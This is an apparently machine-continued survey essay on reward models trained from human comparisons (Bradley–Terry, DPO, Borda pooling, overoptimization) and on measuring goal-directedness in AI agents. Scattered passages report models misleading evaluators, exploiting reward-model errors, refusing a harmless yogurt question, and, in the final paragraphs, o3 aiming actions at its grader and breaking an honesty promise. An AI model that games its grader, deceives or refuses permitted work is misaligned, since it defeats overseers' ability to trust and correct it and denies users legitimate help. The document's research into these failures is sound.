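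People's own second thoughts provide another standard for identifying mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the axiom. Some violations are therefore mistakes by the person's own standard. But second thoughts can also depend on the experimenter. In an older experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to the Allais paradox, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational.

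## What do reward models trained on human comparisons recover?

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question, and 73 of them prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score A about 1 point higher than B. Nobody gave either answer a number, so the 1-point difference comes from a formula that converts how often people prefer A into a difference in score.

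### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option version of the logit model. Training a reward model with it takes four steps:

1. A neural network takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a score r(x, y).
2. For two answers to the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other gives the gap d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).
3. The formula predicts that a person prefers A with probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This is 50 percent for a gap of 0, 73 percent for a gap of 1, 88 percent for 2 and 95 percent for 3.
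4. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

For the banana answers, the gap that fits best is log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 people had preferred A, a larger gap would always fit better, so something else, such as a penalty on large scores, would have to determine the gap's size.

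Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for comparisons to fit the formula. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their numbers. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C.

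When the data break this condition, training finds the scores that fit best, and pairs that people compared more often count for more. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 percent of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers equal scores. If they almost never compare C with A, the best fit scores A about 1 point above B and B about 1 point above C. It predicts that people prefer A to C 88 percent of the time, when they do so only 27 percent of the time.

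### A free constant for each prompt

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the differences between their scores, so it doesn't change any predicted preference. The comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Softmax policies left the value of each state undetermined for the same reason.

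Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of this freedom. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model and then train a language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀ be the original model's policy and λ the strength of the penalty. The new policy π maximizes the average of

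r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores. Developers can therefore replace the score in step 4 with the remaining term and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

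Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example based on engine replacement, with the engine's mileage as the prompt and the action as the answer:

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Reward implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

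The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns. But keeping a low-mileage engine is better than keeping a high-mileage one under the original reward and slightly worse under the implied reward.

This does no harm when a model only chooses among answers to a given prompt. It matters if developers compare scores across prompts or add them up over a conversation. A reply can influence what the user asks next, so a system trained on the total could learn to steer users toward prompts that happen to have high constants. Adding a constant to each state's rewards is not potential shaping, and it can change the best policy whenever actions affect which state comes next.

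### What the comparisons could refute

The Bradley–Terry model builds in several assumptions about raters, and comparisons can test only some of them:

| Assumption | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| One score per answer explains every comparison | Win rates among three or more answers to a prompt |
| The noise is logistic | The same win rates, measured very precisely |
| The noise has the same scale for every prompt | No comparisons within prompts |
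| Raters judge what the developers care about | No comparisons of the same kind |

#### Transitivity in probability

Suppose people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 80 percent of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires them to prefer A to C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 80 percent, the larger of the two rates. Any model with one score per answer and independent, identically distributed noise implies the strong condition. Bradley–Terry is one such model, and it predicts a specific rate of 90 percent.

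Researchers usually assume weak transitivity and look for evidence against it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that finding too little evidence against transitivity is not evidence for it. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails and checks whether the data can rule this out, which requires comparing each pair many times. If people chose A over B, B over C and A over C in exactly 60 of 100 comparisons each, the result would fall just short of establishing transitivity at the usual 5 percent level, so a data set with one rating per pair cannot establish it.

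*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the strong condition on language models' own choices. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared 50 items on each of four tasks, such as which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the violations were too large for any single set of scores with independent noise to produce. They remained even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

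Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches among several consistent rankings, and a mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture used only one ranking, so switching can't fully explain the violations.

Human raters are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent for preferences they had called strong and 59 percent for those they had called slight. The sample is small, but this difference fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose more consistently when the gap in value between two answers is larger. The paper tested reward models only on the strong preferences, so we can learn little from its results about how they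 handle close calls.

#### Noise and a common scale

As with the fruit choices, it can take thousands of repetitions to tell logistic noise from normal noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry also fixes the scale of the noise at 1.

The common scale is harder to check. Suppose people judge medical answers with twice as much noise as cooking answers. A reward model fitted with equal noise for both will halve the gaps between medical answers relative to those between cooking answers. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices would look the same if the medical answers really were closer in quality.

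#### Whether ratings track the goal

Suppose an assistant confidently tells a shopper that a melon is ripe, and the shopper rates the answer highly before cutting the melon open. A reward model can predict such ratings perfectly and still reward false confidence. *RLHS* (2025) argues that such immediate feedback can teach AI systems to mislead people, and proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. Unlike additional immediate ratings, these delayed ratings could reveal the false confidence.

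*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models learn this preference. People may value the extra detail or mistake length for quality, and either would explain the comparisons.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Most reward models combine comparisons from many people without accounting for who made each one. Suppose 60 of 100 raters value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, and the other 40 value B 5 units more than A. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the time and scores higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4. Yet B provides more total utility, because switching from A to B would gain the minority 200 units and lose the majority only 60.

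Noise in people's choices can reveal some of this difference in strength. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the majority picks A 73 percent of the time and the minority picks B more than 99 percent of the time. A then wins only 44 percent of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. But the score reflects strength of preference only if everyone is equally prone to mistakes. A minority that cared no more than the majority but made fewer mistakes would produce the same data. We can't conclude from the choices alone that total utility favors B, because they don't supply a common unit for comparing different people's utilities.

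#### The Borda result

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) first set out this problem for RLHF. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons therefore scores answers higher when they leave out the grants, even though the information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

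They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Ignoring any penalty on large scores, the reason is short:

1. At the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. This happens when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
2. Suppose we count an answer as beating itself half the time. The predicted win rates of all answers then come from the same increasing function of their own scores, so a higher score always goes with a higher average win rate.

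Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but adding a third that nobody thinks is best can change which of the other two comes first. Suppose 60 raters rank A first, then B, then C, and the other 40 rank B first, then C, then A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 70 percent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, but without C it would rank A first.

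Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average utility if hidden differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, and the noise meets a mild condition. But no method can recover that ranking from comparisons in general. If B were worth only 1 more to each of the 40 raters, total utility would favor A by 60 to 40, but noiseless comparisons would be the same as before.

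Different instructions to raters can have the same effect as different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) used data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a model trained on both kinds of judgment. They also trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of this range instead of the average reduced how often the harmful answer ranked higher from 32 to 13 percent.

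#### Later work on varied raters

DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, the reward implied by DPO also orders answers by Borda count.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost by pooling different people's comparisons into one reward model, which it describes as the utility function of a "mythical" user. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method delivers. If β is 10, users in that worst case get at most about a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

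When RLHF limits how far the policy may move from the original model, its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, and keeps the loss close to the unavoidable minimum. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner" in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyze a version that clips rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model produces.

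A reward model that is too simple can contradict even a unanimous preference. Rawat presents a proof by Ge and colleagues for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. In their example, every rater prefers one option to another that is almost identical, but the best-fitting weights reverse the order because they also have to fit disagreements about other options. A reward model that could score each answer separately would preserve the unanimous order if raters compared all pairs equally often, since the option everyone prefers would have the higher Borda count.

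*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of raters, and that identifying them requires people to rank three or more answers. For example, suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the pooled data, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. Rankings of all three answers would reveal the two groups.

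### The parallel with market demand

Economists found a similar problem when they tried to treat a whole market as one rational consumer. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand, which is how much of each good people want at given prices minus how much is available. For an individual, utility maximization restricts this considerably. For a market with at least as many consumers as goods, it implies almost nothing beyond three properties:

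- Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
- The total value of the shortages equals the total value of the surpluses.

As long as no price is close to zero, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some group of utility maximizers. An economist who observes only market totals could therefore almost never refute the hypothesis that every consumer maximizes utility.

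Perfectly consistent raters can also produce any pattern of majority preferences, including cycles. To build a given pattern, we can add two raters for each pair of answers, where A is the one that should win and B the other. One rater ranks A first, B second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the opposite order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, and they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. A cycle in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any rater was inconsistent.

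The analogy fails for the size of the majorities. If 90 percent of raters prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer B to C, at least 80 percent must have both preferences. If each rater has a fixed ranking, those raters must also prefer A to C, so a figure below 80 percent would show that some raters have no fixed ranking.

The causes also differ. In a market, price changes make some people richer and others poorer, depending on what they own. Economists later showed that even consumers with identical preferences can produce almost any excess demand if their incomes differ. Income plays no such role in raters' comparisons, and raters with identical rankings would agree on every comparison if they made no mistakes. Developers can record who made each choice and test each rater separately, which an economist with only market totals cannot do.

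### When a policy optimizes the score

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, which normally come from the same source as the training data. When they then train a language model to get high scores from the reward model, the language model's answers change, and the reward model must score answers unlike those it was trained on.

A reward model that makes few errors on held-out comparisons can still lead a system to choose bad answers. Suppose the model ranks answers correctly except that it gives far too high a score to the 1 percent that contain invented references. About 2 percent of random pairs include such an answer, so the model is right on at least 98 percent of held-out comparisons. But if a system generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has invented references, and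 the system will probably choose it if so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimization will lead to.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only represent a steady increase or decrease. If all the training answers are shorter than 300 words, the best fit is a steady increase, and a policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that when a reward model can't represent people's judgments exactly, the best fit to the original policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the new policy's. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited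 comparisons.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons between answers that the new policy is likely to produce. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model replaced human judges. For a small language model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 63 percent under ordinary training to 74 percent with this method. In a separate run, about two thirds of the gain came from measuring the penalty against a more recent policy instead of the original one, so reweighting explained only part of the improvement.

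Recent benchmark results also show how little a reward model's accuracy can reveal about the policy it produces:

- *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. The correlation between their rank on this benchmark and the rank of the resulting policies was 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for picking the highest-scored of several answers. For two older benchmarks, no correlation exceeded 0.15.

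Other tests identify specific reward model errors that training then exploits. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with heavy emphasis on harmlessness that refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a separate one penalized them. *CriticHack* (2026) examines a visual reward model for robots, which distinguishes success from failure well overall. Training a robot to maximize its scores could make the robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

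A reward can stay reliable when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses an AI judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. It compares these estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy produced in each training run. The estimates differed from the actual rate of correct answers by an average of about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a standard judge, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Human preferences have no answer key, so a similar check would require people to compare the new policy's answers.

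## When does a goal explain more than a description of the behavior?

An observer who has watched the patient gardener all year can sum up the behavior in two rules: the gardener waits beside unripe fruit and picks ripe fruit. As long as nothing about the tree changes, these rules predict every action. Learning that the gardener values ripe fruit at 4 and unripe fruit at 1 would not improve any prediction.

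A goal could still add something by being shorter than the rules, by fitting the behavior better than chance would, or by predicting what the gardener will do once circumstances change. Researchers have turned each idea into a test for goal-directed systems. The tests give different results for a thermostat, a lookup table that lists an expert's action for every state, and an agent that pursues its goal clumsily.

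### Economy

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, they held that a reward function describes a task more succinctly than a policy does. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to its charger across an open floor of 100 by 100 squares. A table listing one of four moves for each of the 10,000 squares takes 20,000 bits, while naming the charger's square takes about 13. Those 13 bits are enough to predict its moves only for someone who already knows the floor plan and how the robot plans. The gardener's policy takes two bits, one for each state of the fruit, so a description of the goal can hardly be shorter.

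The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes two ways of predicting what a system will do. One, the *physical stance*, is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The other, the *intentional stance*, is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it helps us predict.

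*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. For a thermostat, "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as long as "turn on the heating below 20 degrees", so neither description has a clear advantage. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

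They then make the comparison into a calculation, for a system that moves around a small grid with four colored balloons. A *device* chooses each move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so about 280 trillion sets of fixed rules are possible. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, taking a best move with some fixed probability and a wrong one otherwise. The observer gives the two hypotheses equal probability at the start, averages over all the rules, balloons and error rates, and applies Bayes' rule:

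P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better fit:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
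| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favors an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favors an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions to nearby walls would rarely lead there. So a clumsy agent can pass this test easily.

The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. The observer gives a 92 percent probability that the random path came from a device, but a hypothesis that each move is picked at random from four equally likely options would score 138.6, better than either the device or the agent explanation. Another path heads for one balloon and then turns toward a different one. It scores 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, but only 30.3 as an agent that may occasionally change its goal.

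A lookup table copied from an expert makes the same moves as the expert, so it gets the same probability of being an agent. Letting the observer consider every possible program as a device would not fix this. Orseau and colleagues point out that one such program contains an interpreter that works out actions from a goal, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most a constant, the length of that interpreter. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simple planners relies on a similar constant. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for running time, which greatly weakens the equivalence between agent and device descriptions.

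### Fit relative to chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a utility function. For each average utility the agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are softmax policies πₖ, where k multiplies the utilities. At k = 0 the agent acts at random, and a large k makes it nearly perfect.
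2. Find the k whose policy best predicts the agent's actual choices.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability of those choices under πₖ, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

For a single decision with n options, the score is

maxₖ E[ log πₖ(a|s) − log(1/n) ]

and over many decisions the terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse in a corridor sees whether cheese is to its left or right, which are equally likely, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. In a softmax model, the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability eᵏ / (eᵏ + e⁻ᵏ), which is 0.8 when k is log 2. Under this model, the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores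 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The score measures evidence. Over 20 such choices, a typical record of the mouse that chooses the cheese 80 percent of the time is almost 50 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random guessing.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any allowed function achieves. It then depends on what the function may mention:

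| The goal may mention | Always goes to the cheese | Goes to it 80% of the time | Always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Which side the mouse ends up on | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which side the mouse and the cheese are on | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on each side half the time, so a goal that mentions only the mouse's side predicts its moves no better than chance. A goal that may mention both the mouse's side and the cheese's side can reward any fixed rule, which brings back the trivial reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the goal.

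They also tested how a task's difficulty affects the score. In a grid with a cliff along one side, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the actual reward fell as the goal grew because, as with Selten's area, success on an easy task is weak evidence. But when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if only those squares were its goal.

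If a room is too cold half the time and a thermostat always switches the heating correctly, the thermostat scores 0.69 on this measure for keeping the room at the right temperature, the same as the perfect mouse. A copied lookup table scores exactly what the expert scores, because the measure depends only on the policy. A clumsy agent gets a low score, and the observer can't tell whether it lacks skill or interest. A mouse that loves cheese but can't smell it would score 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because k may be negative, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents' scores a minus sign.

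In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that behavioral measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so it scores 0 however hard it searches. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

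Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or keep for later. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a degree of fit between a system and someone's model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary and which causal variables the observer uses. The table for the mouse shows that these choices matter, but they don't make every answer equally good. Once an observer decides that the goal concerns getting the cheese, the mouse that always goes left scores 0.

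### Prediction after a change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug designed for it, but the rock is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue against tests that consider only what a system actually does.

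Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75 percent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should start choosing left. The mouse should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75 percent of the time.

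Experiments like these can also show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it must care about which square it reaches. In all these experiments, the mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, for example through repeated trials.

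The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't change when its environment does.

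A lookup table copied from an expert's behavior also fails when the effects of the actions change. Its entries work well because the expert had a goal, but only the expert can work out new ones. A larger table that listed what the expert would do after each of ten possible changes would pass any test limited to those ten. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of a goal when the tester tries changes that nobody prepared for.

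A clumsy agent passes the test if it responds at all. Suppose a mouse goes right 60 percent of the time when the cheese is usually on the right, and 45 percent of the time when it is usually on the left. The mouse's choices are far from optimal, but they shift toward the cheese. A mouse that couldn't learn where the cheese had gone would look just like a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that agents always respond optimally.

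#### The argument from economics

Economists reason similarly about government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one policy may break down under another, because people adjust their behavior to the new rules. Rawat and Rust compare two responses to this problem with two methods in machine learning. Reduced-form models summarize behavior without inferring preferences, much as imitation learning copies an expert's behavior. Structural models infer the preferences, as inverse reinforcement learning does. A reduced-form model can predict the effects of a new policy if past policies varied enough. Economists need a structural model when a policy has no close precedent, or when they want to know whether it would leave people better off.

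The gardener example shows what a structural model can add. If ripe fruit is worth 4, unripe fruit is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting is best only if an unripe fruit has at least a 37 percent chance of ripening each week. If a cold summer lowers that chance to 30 percent, the gardener should start picking unripe fruit. We could not predict this change from the rule "wait beside an unripe fruit" alone.

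But the gardener's original record, with a 50 percent chance of ripening, fits many pairs of rewards. If unripe fruit is worth nothing, the gardener should keep waiting however small the chance becomes. If it is worth 0.31 times as much as ripe fruit, the gardener should switch as soon as the chance drops below 50 percent. An observer who picks one of these pairs arbitrarily may predict the gardener's behavior in the cold summer no better than by using the rule.

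Even an observer who knows the goal may not be able to predict the response to a change, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. It knows exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of outcome and blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Here are two sets of beliefs the AI could have about these patients:

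| The AI's beliefs | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20% | 80% |
| Second possibility | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs imply the same results for the original patients, so no record of the AI's work with them can show which treatment it would choose for the new ones. The record does show that the AI must believe treatment 1 is between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice, and this condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the original data. To predict behavior after a larger change, an observer needs evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

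### Measurements of language models

A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using all its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring ability first. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. The test had four steps:

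1. In a separate task, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest.
3. They also simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. They compare the model's own towers with both.

If random towers averaged 15 centimeters, the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 and the model's towers averaged 16, the model would score 0.5. A model that measures inaccurately can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

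In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, on tasks involving three to five blocks. None made full use of its abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results, but not to the level its measured ability would allow.

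This design separates ability from effort better than a plain success rate does, but it assumes that the model understands how to combine the smaller tasks and tries at least as hard on them as on the large one. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always understood how to combine the tasks. If a model were equally careless on the small and large tasks, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score shows only that the model did not fully pursue the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note, for example, that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

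Longer tasks make it harder to infer goals from behavior. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of *goal drift*, measured how far agents strayed from their instructions when they faced competing goals or had spent time on an intermediate one. All the agents drifted more over long periods and under pressure, though agents of different ability differed widely. They appeared to drift partly because they became more likely to repeat patterns as their context grew. That looks more like losing track of the instructions than pursuing a rival goal, but drift scores alone would not distinguish the two.

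#### Reading the model's map

An agent that acts on a mistaken belief can also look as if it has no goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such beliefs inside the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids toward a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, but the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 percent in the smallest grids to 79 percent in the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 67 percent in mazes.

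The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In mazes, the figure was only 37 percent. These errors fit a model that pursues the goal with an imprecise picture of the grid.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. With only four possible moves, and often two equally good ones, some wrong moves would match a wrong map by luck. Overall, the model's moves agreed with the real grid about 87 percent of the time and with the reconstructed one 82.5 percent of the time. The researchers changed the model's moves only when they altered its internal activity across all layers at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they decoded.

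In another experiment in the same study, the model made mistakes that poor navigation doesn't easily explain. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. It reached the goal in 99 percent of these runs, so it could find the way. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

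#### What models write and what they do

Some researchers look for goals in what models write. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) analyzed 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. The winning condition appeared in 58.5 percent of Gemini's plans, compared with 3.1 percent of Claude's, 1.4 percent of Kimi's and 0.4 percent of GPT-5.1's. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned winning, and 4.1 on other turns. But these averages combine all the models, and Gemini wrote most of the plans that mentioned winning, so the gap may reflect Gemini's skill. A model can also try to win without writing about it.

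Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to reveal reward-seeking on two versions of OpenAI's o3. The models reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader more often, in 39 to 42 percent.

In the main experiment, the later version of o3 broke its promise to be honest, but the copy that believed the grader favored honesty usually kept the same promise. Inability therefore cannot explain the broken promise.
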